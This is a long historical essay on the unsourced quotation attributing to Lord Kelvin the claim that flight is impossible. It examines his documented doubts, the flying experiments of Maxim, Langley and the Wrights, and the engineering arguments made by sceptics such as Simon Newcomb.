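# Lord Kelvin's "flight is impossible" as a warning about expert forecasts

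## Who was Lord Kelvin, and how far had flight come by the 1890s?

The physicist Lord Kelvin is widely said to have declared in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible." Eight years later, on 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew one at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Nobody has found a source for Kelvin's sentence, though a letter of 1896 and press reports of 1902 show that he did doubt flight. People tell the story as a warning about confident experts, and some now use it against experts who doubt that advanced artificial intelligence is near. Whether it makes a good warning depends partly on who Kelvin was and what a well-informed person could have known about flight at the time.

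### Kelvin's standing

William Thomson (1824–1907), who became Lord Kelvin late in life, took the chair of natural philosophy (physics) at Glasgow at 22 and held it for 53 years. *In praise of Lord Kelvin* (Saxon, 2007) calls him the dominant figure in science in the second half of the nineteenth century. Saxon holds a Glasgow chair named after Kelvin and is hardly neutral, but people at the time spoke of Kelvin in similar terms. In *Lord Kelvin*, Scientific American's obituary of December 1907, Thomas Edison credits him with "the master mind in science".

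Much of that reputation came from thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Kelvin introduced the word, worked out an absolute scale of temperature, and in 1851 gave one of the standard statements of the second law, which limits how much work any engine can draw from heat. The public knew him better for the telegraph cable under the Atlantic. The first cable failed in 1858, after a rival electrician kept raising the voltage until the insulation broke down. Kelvin instead built receivers sensitive enough to detect a very faint signal. The cable of 1866 worked, and Queen Victoria knighted him for it. He later designed a compass that read correctly on iron ships and a device for measuring the sea's depth from a moving steamer, and he took out 75 patents. In 1892 he became the first scientist to receive a peerage. He was also president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science,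 from 1890 to 1895, so in the year of the supposed remark he was about the closest thing Britain had to an official voice on science.

Flight seemed to suit Kelvin's expertise. A flying machine needs an engine, and he had helped to found the theory of engines. Unlike most theorists, he also had a record of making difficult machinery work. Hiram Maxim, an American-born engineer who built the best-known flying machine of the 1890s, regarded him as an authority on flight. In *Artificial and Natural Flight* (1908), Maxim complains at length about mathematicians who write on the subject, then names three who understood it thoroughly, including Kelvin.

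The word "impossible" also had particular force coming from Kelvin. In an earlier essay, *Natural and Artificial Flight*, Maxim recalls that when he began his experiments, people saw anyone trying to build a heavier-than-air machine much as they saw inventors of perpetual motion. Perpetual motion is impossible, and physicists are sure of this partly because of Kelvin's version of the second law of thermodynamics, which begins "It is impossible". People could easily mistake the same word from him about aircraft for a law of nature, when it could only have been a judgement about engineering from a man who had never built an aircraft.

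### Balloons, airships, gliders and aeroplanes

Victorians used "aerial navigation" for any controlled travel through the air, and it covered machines that work on different principles. A balloon floats because the gas inside it is lighter than air. It drifts with the wind, but balloons still carried mail out of Paris during the German siege of 1870. An engine, a propeller and a rudder turn a balloon into a steerable, or "dirigible", airship.

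A heavier-than-air machine has no lifting gas, so it stays up only while its wings or rotors move through the air. A glider does this without an engine, by descending gradually or riding a rising current. A powered winged machine uses an engine to keep its speed, so it can fly level or climb.

Old quotations about flight are easy to misread because the vocabulary was loose. Writers around 1900 often used "airship" for flying machines of every kind. "Aeroplane" could mean a whole winged machine or just one flat lifting surface, and Maxim writes of a single machine carrying many "aeroplanes". A person could also be hopeful about one kind of aircraft and scornful of another, and for years most optimism was about gas-filled craft. Four years after the Wrights first flew, the page of Scientific American that carried Kelvin's obituary also reported that the United States Army was inviting bids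 for dirigible balloons to carry two men at twenty miles an hour. The magazine expected specifications for aeroplanes to come later.

### Lift, power and control

In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright sorted the obstacles to a flying machine into three classes: the wings, the engine, and balancing and steering the machine in flight.

A wing tilted slightly upward pushes air down as it moves forward, and the reaction pushes the wing up. A larger or faster wing produces more lift. The engine has to overcome the air's resistance to the machine's forward motion without being too heavy, because every extra pound of engine needs more lift, which in turn needs more power. A flying machine therefore needs an engine that weighs little for each horsepower it delivers.

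Control is the least obvious of the three difficulties. A boat only turns left or right, but an aircraft can also pitch its nose up or down and roll onto one wing, and a gust can suddenly start any of these movements. In 1901 Wilbur thought the other two difficulties were already partly solved, leaving control. Culick, a historian of the Wrights' engineering, judges that their greatest technical achievement was finding a way to control all three movements.

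Experimenters disagreed about where to start. Wright and Wright recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that one school, led by Maxim and the American astronomer Samuel Langley, started with engines. The other, which followed the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, wanted to learn to fly before adding a motor.

### From Maxim to Langley, 1894–1896

Maxim, who had made his name with the machine gun, built a huge steam-driven flying machine that ran on an 1,800-foot railway track at Baldwyn's Park in Kent. With water, fuel and three men aboard, it weighed a little under 8,000 pounds. To keep it from flying off uncontrolled, he fixed wooden guard rails about two feet above the steel ones and fitted extra wheels that would press up against the guard rails as soon as the machine rose.

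On 31 July 1894 Maxim made three runs, each at a higher steam pressure. On the first, all the wheels stayed on the lower track. On the second, the machine hovered between the two sets of rails. On the third, the propellers pushed with a force of more than 2,000 pounds, and after about 600 feet the machine was completely off the lower track and pressing against the upper one. He estimated that the wings were then lifting at least 10,000 pounds. At 900 feet a rear axle buckled under the strain. The machine broke free, tore up about a hundred feet of guard rail and sank onto the turf when Maxim shut off the steam. A loose timber had gone through the lower framework and damaged a propeller.

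Accounts of the run differ on its speed. Maxim gives 40 miles an hour, Bodleian Libraries' *The Flying Machine of Hiram Maxim* gives 45, and The Spectator of 18 August 1894, which placed Kelvin among the onlookers, gives 60. The Bodleian account also puts the time off the track at eight seconds, and Cambridge University Library's *Manuscripts Image of the Month* puts the distance in the air at about 150 metres. Eight seconds at 40 miles an hour comes to about 143 metres, so Maxim's figure fits the other evidence best.

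The test showed that an engine could lift itself, a large machine and a crew. It didn't show whether the machine could be controlled in flight, because the rails steered it until they broke. Maxim wrote afterwards that the next problem was how to steer such a machine once it was free of the ground. He never solved it, and the Wrights report that he gave up after spending $100,000.

Lilienthal, by contrast, hung beneath his wings, launched himself from hills and balanced by swinging his body. Culick calls him the first hang-glider pilot. The Wrights later explained why balancing this way had limits. Gusts disturb a large wing more than a small one, but the pilot's body weighs the same and can move only so far. Lilienthal crashed and died in August 1896.

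Langley, meanwhile, succeeded with an unmanned model. He ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, which made him something like the unofficial chief scientist of the United States. On 6 May 1896, a catapult on a houseboat in the Potomac River launched his Aerodrome No. 5, a steam-driven model 13 feet long and weighing 25 pounds. According to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* (2021), it flew about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds, climbing in wide circles until the steam ran out, and then settled gently on the water. Its engine produced about one horsepower. A second model, No. 6, flew farther that November.

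By the end of 1896, a very large machine had lifted its own weight and a small one had flown well with nobody aboard, but the man with the most practice at flying was dead. Nobody had yet combined these achievements, and respectable people generally did not expect anyone to. Peter Jakab, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told Air & Space Magazine that a young engineer of the 1890s would hardly have considered flight as a career. The Wrights wrote that by 1900 the public had put believers in flight in the same class as inventors of perpetual motion.

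### The Wrights and Langley's last attempts, 1899–1908

The Wrights made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. News of Lilienthal's death revived their childhood interest in flight, and in 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for reading material. *Dayton Aviation* quotes his description of himself in the letter as "an enthusiast, but not a crank". The reply included a list of works by Langley and others.

The brothers worked on control first. They gave up on balancing by shifting the pilot's weight and built wings that the pilot could twist, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and the wind supplied the force to restore balance. They flew their first glider in 1900 and a larger one in 1901, but both lifted far less than the published tables of air pressure predicted. After some hesitation, the brothers discarded the tables, built their own testing apparatus and measured nearly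 fifty wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. In the autumn of 1902 they made almost a thousand glides with a glider based on the new figures, some longer than 600 feet and some in winds of 36 miles an hour.

Only then did the Wrights add an engine. No manufacturer would supply a suitable one, so they built their own. They meant it to weigh no more than 200 pounds, and it sustained about 12 horse-power. That is about 17 pounds per horse-power, while Maxim had estimated that a complete steam plant could weigh less than 11. The comparison makes steam look better than it was, because a steam engine uses up water and fuel quickly. Still, it suggests that a lack of light engines did not prevent flight in the later 1890s. The Wrights needed less power because they wasted less of it. Their propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, which by their own figures was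 about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed.

By then Langley had spent $50,000 of War Department money on a full-sized aerodrome with a petrol engine. His assistant Charles Manly sat in it for two launches from the houseboat, on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and went into the river both times. Langley told the press that the launching gear had snagged the machine on the first attempt. Jakab blames the design, saying that Langley had simply enlarged his models and that a structure that held together at 25 pounds could not carry the loads on a machine four times the size. Newspapers were merciless, and *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, an editorial of the time, called their comments more regrettable than the crash.

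Nine days after the second crash, the Wrights made four flights into a wind of more than twenty miles an hour. Orville's first lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet over the ground, or about 540 feet through the air because of the headwind. Wilbur's last went 852 feet in 59 seconds. All four were shorter than the flight of Langley's model in 1896. The National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight* counts them as the first aeroplane flights because a pilot was aboard and in control, and because the machine kept its speed and landed on ground as high as its starting point. Maxim's run of 1894 did not meet these criteria.

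Wright State University Libraries' *December 17 1903 Success Four Flights* (2017) records that Orville sent home a telegram beginning "Success four flights Thursday morning", which his father copied into his diary. HistoryNet's *The First Powered Flight by the Wright Brothers* attributes the lack of wider attention to the brothers' fear that rivals would steal their ideas. The brothers' own account adds another reason. In the spring of 1904 they invited the Dayton newspapers to a trial, and about a dozen pressmen watched the machine slide off the end of its track without rising. When longer flights followed, the reporters were unimpressed, since airships had already stayed up for longer and they saw no essential difference between the two. By October 1905 the Wrights could circle a field for more than half an hour, but general doubt lasted until 1908, when Wilbur flew before crowds in France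 and Orville flew for the Army near Washington. Kelvin had died before these demonstrations, on 17 December 1907, exactly four years after the flights at Kitty Hawk.

### The society that wrote to Kelvin

Kelvin wrote his surviving letter on flight because a small club, the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain, was short of members. The society began in January 1866 at the London house of the Duke of Argyll, whose scientific reputation was supposed to protect it from mockery but only partly did. In *The Late Mr. F. W. Brearey*, an obituary of the society's first secretary, Baden-Powell recalls that Brearey was ridiculed whenever another experiment failed. The obituary also mentions a correspondent who proposed to propel balloons with hawks harnessed in little leather breeches. But serious builders joined too, including Maxim and Lilienthal. In 1866 the Duke himself had shrewdly guessed that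 if people ever navigated the air, they would do it in vessels that carried several passengers and did not depend on muscle.

Brearey died in January 1896, after thirty years in the post. Baden Baden-Powell, an officer in the Scots Guards and a younger brother of the founder of the Boy Scouts, took over. He had bought his own balloon and had gone up as high as 300 feet in a basket hanging from a train of kites. The University of Houston's *Baden Baden-Powell* says the society had shrunk to three members when he set out to rebuild it. That count probably leaves out people who had drifted away, but the society was plainly close to extinction. Baden-Powell started a new journal, first published in January 1897, and sought distinguished members.

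One of the people he asked was Kelvin, who refused in a letter dated 8 December 1896. Lilienthal had died four months before the letter, and Langley's second model had flown about three-quarters of a mile ten days before it.

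## Did Kelvin say that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible?

Kelvin's letter to Baden-Powell makes clear that he expected little from flying machines. Whether he ever called them impossible is harder to establish. Calling flight impossible means that nobody will ever manage it. Saying that it will never be of practical use is a weaker claim, and saying that it won't come soon is weaker still. In his recorded remarks, which run from 1894 to 1907, Kelvin moves between these positions. The remarks also vary widely in reliability, because he signed only two of them and the rest come from reporters or a biographer.

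### Compliments and a formula, 1894

Kelvin's earliest remarks on flying machines were friendly. In August 1894, shortly after Maxim's machine broke loose from its rails, the British Association for the Advancement of Science discussed flight at its annual meeting in Oxford. The Spectator noted that Kelvin and Lord Rayleigh, another leading physicist, had complimented Maxim but had given no opinion on the practical value of his experiment. Langley guessed that flying machines would become practical within ten years. The following winter's volume of Popular Science Monthly described Kelvin and Rayleigh as enthusiastic and expecting early success.

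These two accounts are second-hand and disagree, and the scientific press does not settle the matter. The discussion took place on Friday 10 August, at a joint sitting of the physicists and the engineers. Kelvin lectured on the resistance solids meet when moving through fluids, and Maxim then described his machine. According to Nature's report on the engineering section (30 August 1894), a crowd came to hear Maxim and paid so little attention to the first three speakers, including Kelvin, that the speakers were hard to follow. The reporter names Rayleigh, Langley and Maxim among those who discussed flight and records no comment by Kelvin on the machine. Nature's overview of the meeting, *The British Association* (1894), mentions the session only in passing. Its writer was more excited by the announcement of a new gas in the atmosphere, later named argon.

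Kelvin did publish a letter about flight under his own name that month. He wrote it to *Nature* a week after the discussion, under the heading *Towards the Efficiency of Sails, Windmills, Screw-Propellers, in Water and Air, and Aeroplanes*. By "aeroplanes" he meant flat lifting surfaces. Maxim had given the meeting measurements of the force of the air on a thin plate that sloped at about one in eight and moved at sixty miles an hour. Kelvin calculated that this force was about 53 times what the old theoretical formula predicted, and five or ten times what a formula of Rayleigh's gave. He wrote that he had always distrusted the published theories but had not known how wildly they fell short.

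He then offered a formula of his own. For a long, narrow plate of length *l* and breadth *a*, moving at speed *V* and tilted at a small angle *i*, he gave the force as

2π *V*² × sin *i* × cos *i* × *l* × *a*

This leaves out the density of the air and the friction along the surface. At a slope of one in eight, it gives a force a hundred times the old prediction and nearly double what Maxim had measured. Most of the force on a slightly tilted plate is lift, so Kelvin's figure implied that flying machines would be easier to support than Maxim's experiments suggested.

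Kelvin made no forecast in this letter, but it does show that the doubts he had about flying machines by 1896 did not come from a belief that the air was too thin to hold up a wing.

### The 1895 sentence

The sentence "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" is attributed to Kelvin in 1895, but nobody has matched it to a letter, lecture or newspaper report from that year. Wikiquote's editors trace it to *The Experts Speak*, a collection of failed predictions that Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky published in 1984. An earlier printing may well turn up, but it would be evidence that Kelvin said it only if it could be traced to someone who heard him or read the words in his lifetime.

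The St Andrews mathematics archive, a widely used online collection of biographies, repeats the sentence without a source. *Science Quotes by Baron William Thomson Kelvin*, on the website Today in Science History, marks it as a misquotation with no known authentic source for that wording, and adds that at best it is consistent with doubts Kelvin did express. The second treatment seems fairer.

Even the wording of the quotation varies. In *What was the context of Lord Kelvin's infamous statement about flying machines?*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, someone asks where the sentence comes from and nobody can say. One reply gives a longer version beginning "I can state flatly that", which sounds more like speech but has no better source than the short one.

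The year 1895 is also suspicious. In 2010 the business website GreenBiz used the sentence as a daily quotation during a climate conference. Its *Quote for Sept. 22, 2010* has the heading "Lord Kelvin, 1895" and describes him as president of the Royal Society, an office he left in 1895. Perhaps somebody added the office and its last year to an undated saying, and later writers mistook that year for the date of the remark. This is a guess, but it would explain why the sentence has an exact year but no day, place or listener.

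The lack of a source doesn't prove that Kelvin never said it, and he could easily have said something similar in private. A public declaration is much less likely, because flight was in the news after Maxim's trial and newspapers would probably have reported the president of the Royal Society dismissing it outright. Baden-Powell's invitation is also weak evidence against a public declaration. He was trying to rescue the Aeronautical Society and would have had little reason to invite someone who had just announced that its main object was impossible, unless he was writing to every famous scientist he could think of.

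### The letter of 8 December 1896

The 1896 letter is far better evidence. Kelvin wrote it himself, an image of the handwritten original is online, and Today in Science History prints all three sentences of it.

Kelvin begins with a pun, saying he is afraid he is "not in the flight" for aerial navigation. He says Baden-Powell's work with kites greatly interested him, but he has "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expects no good results "from any of the trials we hear of". He concludes that Baden-Powell will therefore understand that he would not care to be a member.

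People who quote the letter usually leave out the kites, which Kelvin praised in the same sentence in which he dismissed aerial navigation. The kites were heavier than air and had lifted Baden-Powell off the ground. But a kite on a string cannot travel where its passenger wants to go, and Kelvin's doubt was about free, controlled flight.

Kelvin's remark about current trials covers only the experiments that people were talking about in 1896. His "molecule of faith" remark is broader, and a reader could fairly take it to mean that he expected no useful flying machine at any date he cared about. Still, he was describing his own confidence, not stating a law of physics, and he gave no argument. He was also writing privately to turn down an invitation. There is no sign that he meant to advise the public or discourage inventors, although he might have chosen softer words if he had thought the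 society's prospects were even fair.

### What reporters heard in 1902

Kelvin's next known remarks come from a visit to the United States in the spring of 1902, when he was 77. They are harder to use as evidence because they survive only in newspaper reporters' accounts.

Kelvin landed in New York on 19 April and talked to reporters. The New York Times printed some of his answers the next day, and the message-board discussion reproduces them. They are about dirigible balloons. The Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had steered a small airship around the Eiffel Tower the previous October, and the reporters evidently wanted Kelvin's opinion of it. Kelvin called Santos-Dumont a very bright young man but said his airship was not practicable. He said that dirigible balloons would never carry passengers from place to place, that there "never can be any commercial value" in them, and that the whole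 thing was "a delusion and a snare". He does not mention winged machines in the quoted passage.

This may be consistent with Kelvin's 1896 statement, which exempted ballooning from his disbelief. He could accept drifting balloons while doubting that anyone would make a useful vehicle out of a gasbag and an engine.

Silvanus Thompson, a physicist who knew Kelvin, gives a second version of Kelvin's views in his *Life of Lord Kelvin* (1910). He quotes a remark about flight from the American trip as "preserved by the press", without naming a newspaper or a date. The remark opens with the same attack on Santos-Dumont's airship as "a delusion and a snare". Kelvin then says that "some day, no doubt," someone will invent a flying machine that a person can navigate with no balloon attached, but that the day when people will soar around like birds is "a long way off".

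If Kelvin said this, he either never believed the 1895 sentence or had stopped believing it by then. He granted that a heavier-than-air machine was possible, and even that someone was sure to invent one, but denied that it would happen soon. The phrase about a delusion and a snare appears in both this account and Thompson's, which suggests that Thompson's source was another paper's report of the same conversation in New York, though Kelvin may have used the phrase more than once.

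A third report suggests otherwise. In an interview that apparently ran in the Newark Advocate on 26 April, Kelvin ruled out practical success for both the balloon and the aeroplane. One participant in the discussion, who had read a transcript, took him to mean that such flight was impracticable and always would be, but noted that this is far from calling it impossible.

Within a few weeks, American newspapers had reported Kelvin as saying that a navigable flying machine would certainly come one day and that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. Both statements could reflect his views, since a machine might fly under control but be too expensive or dangerous to use for transport. His complaint about dirigibles was also about practicality, since Santos-Dumont's airship did fly. But the two reports differ so much in tone that one reporter probably sharpened his answer or another softened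 it.

Other coverage of the trip gives no reason to trust the exact wording of Kelvin's reported remarks. *Happy Martians May Soon Walk Along Manhattan's Great Midway* (1902), a newspaper item of 11 May, reports that Kelvin declared at Delmonico's restaurant that Martians were signalling to Broadway because its electric lights had caught their attention. Presumably either Kelvin or the reporter was joking. Serious reports also contain smaller errors. *America in the Lead* (1902), on a reception for Kelvin at Columbia University, calls him English, though he was born in Ireland and made his career in Glasgow.

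Thompson's version is supported by the fact that he knew Kelvin and thought it worth keeping. But Thompson also admired Kelvin, and by 1910 Louis Blériot had flown across the English Channel, so a biographer in his position, choosing between two old press cuttings, would naturally have preferred the one in which Kelvin said "no doubt". It is fairly safe to say that in 1902, less than two years before the flights at Kitty Hawk, Kelvin expected nothing useful from flying machines in the near future, since both reports agree on this.

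### A joke in Leicester, 1907

Kelvin's last known remark on the subject is a joke, also reported by Thompson. On 31 July 1907, less than five months before his death, Kelvin thanked the astronomer David Gill for his presidential address to the British Association at Leicester, which had taken the audience on a tour of the universe. Kelvin said they had travelled not on "aeroplanes that would not fly" but on the stronger wings of the scientific imagination.

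Thompson is paraphrasing, so the words may not be exactly Kelvin's. It is also unclear whether the joke was about all aeroplanes or only the many that had failed. In 1907 few people in Britain believed in the Wrights' long flights of 1905, although Santos-Dumont had flown a winged machine before a crowd in Paris in autumn 1906. The joke suggests that Kelvin still found aeroplanes faintly ridiculous, but it does not show that he thought they could never fly. He may have been relying on his audience's opinion as much as his own to get a laugh.

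### The other famous mistakes

Lists of bad predictions often put the 1895 sentence alongside three other doubtful attributions to Kelvin: that X-rays were a hoax, that radio had no future and that physics had nothing new left to discover. Together they make him look wrong about everything, which makes it easier to believe that he made the remark about flight.

The X-ray saying is the easiest to check. On 17 January 1896, Kelvin wrote to Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered the rays, that he had seen only the photographs when he sent his earlier thanks. Now that he had read the paper, he was "very much astonished and delighted", and he warmly congratulated Röntgen on a great discovery. Kelvin may have scoffed at the first newspaper stories, but any disbelief was over within three weeks of Röntgen submitting the paper.

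If Kelvin ever said that radio had no future, he had changed his mind by 1902. In June 1898 he visited Guglielmo Marconi's station at Alum Bay on the Isle of Wight and sent messages through fifteen miles of "ether", as he recalled in a 1906 letter to The Times that Thompson summarises. On his American trip in 1902, he told a gathering of scientists that wireless telegraphy across the oceans would soon succeed, according to The Spectator of 26 April. *America in the Lead* reports his prediction that Marconi would circle the world with his system. He and Lady Kelvin then sent their farewell to America by Marconi wireless from the ship home.

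The saying about physics supposedly comes from the British Association's meeting of 1900. A contributor to *The Wright Flyer*, another Straight Dope discussion, repeats an explanation credited to the physicist Steven Weinberg. In this account, the American physicist Albert Michelson gave a lecture in Chicago in which he quoted an unnamed "eminent physicist" as saying that future truths would be found in the sixth decimal place, and a listener assumed that he meant Kelvin. A message board is weak authority for this, but Kelvin's own words also suggest that the saying was not his, since he does not seem to have thought physics was finished. Thompson reports that in September 1901 Kelvin told the British Association that everyone was agnostic about most things in nature because they did not know them. In January 1907 he gave a paper on the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was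 supposed to carry light, and afterwards complained to Rayleigh that the newspapers had reported only the "wail of grief" at the end.

Kelvin did make mistakes in old age, and they are better documented than the famous ones. According to Thompson, he wrote to The Times in August 1906 to warn against concluding that one element could turn into another because radium produced helium. He also denied that radium was the source of the heat of the sun or the earth. A year later, at the same Leicester meeting where he joked about aeroplanes, he insisted that the atom was indivisible while younger physicists discussed what it was made of. The invented quotations probably stuck because they fitted a reputation he had partly earned. But four similar sayings on one list are not independent evidence when the compilers may all have copied from one another.

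### What a careful writer can say

The only doubt about flying machines that Kelvin certainly put in writing concerned their prospects as he saw them in December 1896. Anyone who wants a quotation can write: "In 1896 Lord Kelvin said in a private letter that he had 'not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning.'" Adding that he was speaking as president of the Royal Society would be wrong, because he had left that office the year before.

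A writer can quote one of the 1902 remarks with a label such as "according to press reports", but should mention that another contradicts it. Kelvin may have thought that aeroplanes would never be practical, or that they would come one day but not soon, and the reports are not good enough to show which. He does not deny in any of the dated remarks that a heavier-than-air machine could ever fly.

The 1895 sentence therefore has no support beyond repetition. Even writing that Kelvin "reportedly" said it is not careful enough, since nobody has produced a report of him saying it. A writer who needs the famous words should present them as a later saying about Kelvin that generalizes a narrower doubt he expressed.

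## Why did Kelvin and other experts doubt flight, and where did they go wrong?

Kelvin's only recorded reason for doubting that people would travel by air was about balloons. When a reporter asked him in the Newark interview of April 1902 why he thought an airship impracticable, he answered that "no motive power can drive a balloon through the air." The reporter took this as an objection to the balloon's bulk and asked whether the aeroplane was any better. "No more than the other," Kelvin said, and gave no reason.

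Taken literally, Kelvin's remark about balloons was false when he made it. Octave Chanute, a retired American engineer who advised the Wrights, reported in a paper he read thirteen days after the Kitty Hawk flights that the French army's airship *La France* had reached about 14 miles an hour by 1885 and had returned to its shed on five of its seven public outings (Chanute, 1904). Santos-Dumont's prize-winning airship of 1901 reached about 19. Kelvin knew about Santos-Dumont, so he presumably meant that no engine could drive a balloon fast enough to be useful. That was a fair point in 1902, because winds of 20 miles an hour are common and doubling an airship's speed takes about eight times the power.

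But the difficulty shrinks as airships grow. A balloon's lift increases with the cube of its length, while air resistance increases roughly with the square, so a bigger airship can carry more engine for each pound of resistance. Chanute expected a craft as large as Count Zeppelin's 420-foot airship of 1900 to reach 30 miles an hour or more with a powerful motor. In September 1907, three months before Kelvin died, a British army airship circled over Farnborough and then made a second ascent with three people aboard, as the Press Association's *Two Successful Trials Under Perfect Control* reported.

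### Kelvin's papers of 1894

Kelvin might have had better reasons than the one he gave a reporter, and his work on air resistance is the obvious place to look for them. The bibliography in Thompson's biography lists four items on the resistance of fluids to moving solids, all from August to October 1894. None of the nearly one hundred titles that follow mentions flight or air resistance.

The 1894 papers were encouraging about lift. In the old theory, the force on a tilted plate depended on the square of the sine of its angle, so halving a small angle cut the force to a quarter. In Kelvin's formula, halving the angle only halves the force. Wings work at small angles, where they meet little resistance, so this difference could decide whether a machine needed a wing of reasonable size or an impractically large one.

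The formula in Kelvin's August letter to *Nature* was four times too large. *Mathematical and Physical Papers* (Kelvin, 1910), which Joseph Larmor edited after Kelvin's death, has ½π where the letter had 2π, in agreement with the derivation Kelvin published two months after the letter. At a slope of one in eight, the correction lowers his estimate from a hundred times the old prediction to about twenty-five times, roughly half of the fifty-three times that Maxim had measured. Kelvin called the formula a guess and correctly suspected that it was too low. Modern theory for a long, thin wing gives about fifty times the old prediction, close to Maxim's measurement.

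Kelvin also saw part of what the older theories lacked. Rayleigh's calculation assumed a region of still fluid behind the plate. Kelvin attacked that assumption in *On the Doctrine of Discontinuity of Fluid Motion*, citing measurements by the meteorologist William Dines on a disc facing a 60-mile-an-hour wind. The pressure at the middle of the back fell by nearly half as much as the pressure in front rose. The air was therefore pulling the disc as well as pushing it, and suction above a wing supplies much of its lift.

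In the papers, Kelvin calculated the force on a plate but did not address engines, structures or control, so they contain no grounds for the doubts he expressed two years later.

### Newcomb's argument from size

Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of the time, made a much fuller sceptical case in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901. He declined to say outright that a flying machine was impossible. If he did, he wrote, people would remind him of the philosophers who had called things impossible that later happened. The warning now attached to Kelvin's name was already a familiar reply in 1901.

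Newcomb compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. The larger weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing surface. He concluded that small machines have the advantage, that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would require some new metal or some new force.

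The argument needs one more step, because lift also depends on speed:

lift = ½ × *ρ* × *V*² × *S* × *C*

Here *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and tilt. In level flight, lift equals weight. If each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load, the machine must fly √2, or 1.41, times as fast. Power is drag multiplied by speed. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, each pound of machine therefore needs 1.41 times the power. Applied to the Wright Flyer of 1903, the rule gives these figures:

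| | Wright Flyer | Same design, twice the size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with pilot | 750 lb | 6,000 lb | ×8 |
| Wing area | 510 sq ft | 2,040 sq ft | ×4 |
| Wing loading | 1.5 lb per sq ft | 2.9 lb per sq ft | ×2 |
| Speed through the air | 31 mph | 43 mph | ×1.41 |
| Engine power | 12 hp | 136 hp | ×11.3 |
| Power per 100 lb | 1.6 hp | 2.3 hp | ×1.41 |

Newcomb was right about how weight and area scale. He went wrong in saying that the larger machine could overcome its disadvantage "only by reducing the thickness of its parts", since it could also fly faster. The scaling rule makes large machines harder to build, but it doesn't rule out any size by itself. Any limit also depends on the weight of the best available engine and the strength of the best available structure. A Boeing 747 weighs about a thousand times as much as the Flyer and carries about ninety times the load on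 each square foot of wing, which is possible because it flies about eighteen times as fast.

Engines weren't close to their limit in 1903. The Flyer's weighed about 17 pounds per horsepower, and a machine twice the size would have needed one of about 12 if the engine made up the same share of the total weight. Langley's assistant Manly had already built an engine that weighed about four pounds per horsepower. Newcomb also thought that an engine eight times as heavy would produce less than eight times the power. But Maxim had reported from experience some years earlier that engines of 200 to 400 horsepower could be lighter for their power than engines of one or two. He added that the pilot's weight matters less as the machine grows.

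Structure was the more serious limit. Maxim admitted that larger machines are relatively weaker. Many parts of his own machine had turned out too weak, and stronger ones added about 2,000 pounds. Newcomb thought the problem called for a miraculous material, a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Aluminium very nearly meets the weight limit, but no known metal that thin would be stiff enough. The Wrights got stiffness from shape instead. They stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced one wing above the other with posts and wires, much like a bridge. Chanute, who had built bridges, had already tried a braced two-winged glider in 1896.

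Better design mattered as much as size. If Langley's 25-pound model of 1896 were enlarged to the weight of the Flyer, it would need to fly at about 44 miles an hour and use 53 horsepower, according to the scaling rule. The Flyer needed only 31 miles an hour and 12 horsepower because its wings and propellers were much more efficient. Newcomb had compared two machines "exactly alike", but builders could improve the design when they made a larger machine.

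Newcomb's forecast about insects was also out of date when he published it. Langley's model, which weighed much more than an insect, had flown five years earlier, though Newcomb may not have counted a model as a successful flyer.

The sceptics were right that flight uses a lot of power. By Chanute's figures, a locomotive could haul about 4,000 pounds per horsepower on level track, while flying models had supported only 30 to 55. The Flyer supported about 62. After aeroplanes had become established, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester likened the effort of staying up to driving up a slope of 7 or 8 per cent, with ordinary wind resistance added, in *The Flying-Machine*. Newcomb could reasonably doubt that flying from Boston to New York would be cheaper than taking the train, but his doubt that it would be quicker was a worse guess.

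### Landing and control

Newcomb's other objection was that a flying machine could not safely slow down. In 1901 he compared it to a ship that sinks whenever its engine fails. He returned to the point on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's first crash, in an article excerpted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*. He imagined an aeroplane travelling at several hundred feet per second, held up by speed alone. Once its owner stopped, Newcomb wrote, "he falls a dead mass." He did not think any inventor had offered a convincing solution, even on paper.

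Glider pilots had been showing for years how to land without power. When the engine stops, the pilot lowers the nose and the machine glides down, with gravity keeping up its speed. Near the ground, the pilot raises the nose. The wings then produce more lift at a given speed, so the machine can slow down without dropping, and the extra drag helps slow it. Newcomb had considered tilting the wings more steeply, but he counted the added resistance as a disadvantage.

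The manoeuvre depends on controlling the machine's pitch, which the Wrights did with a movable surface in front of the wings. Landing into a headwind also helped, because it slowed the machine over the ground. Newcomb had identified a real danger, though. A pilot who raises the nose too far loses lift abruptly, and such stalls killed many early aviators. Chanute wrote that nothing but "practise, practise, practise" would teach a person to manage a machine in the air, and he considered Lilienthal's more than 2,000 glides the right kind of training.

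### How far off did flight seem?

The most extreme forecast of the period appeared in a New York Times editorial, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's machine first fell into the Potomac. The editorial compared the inventors' task with the evolution of wings in birds and suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The writer was plainly making fun of Langley, so the number is poor evidence of what engineers believed. George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, was a more serious doubter who had called hopes for flying machines "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd".

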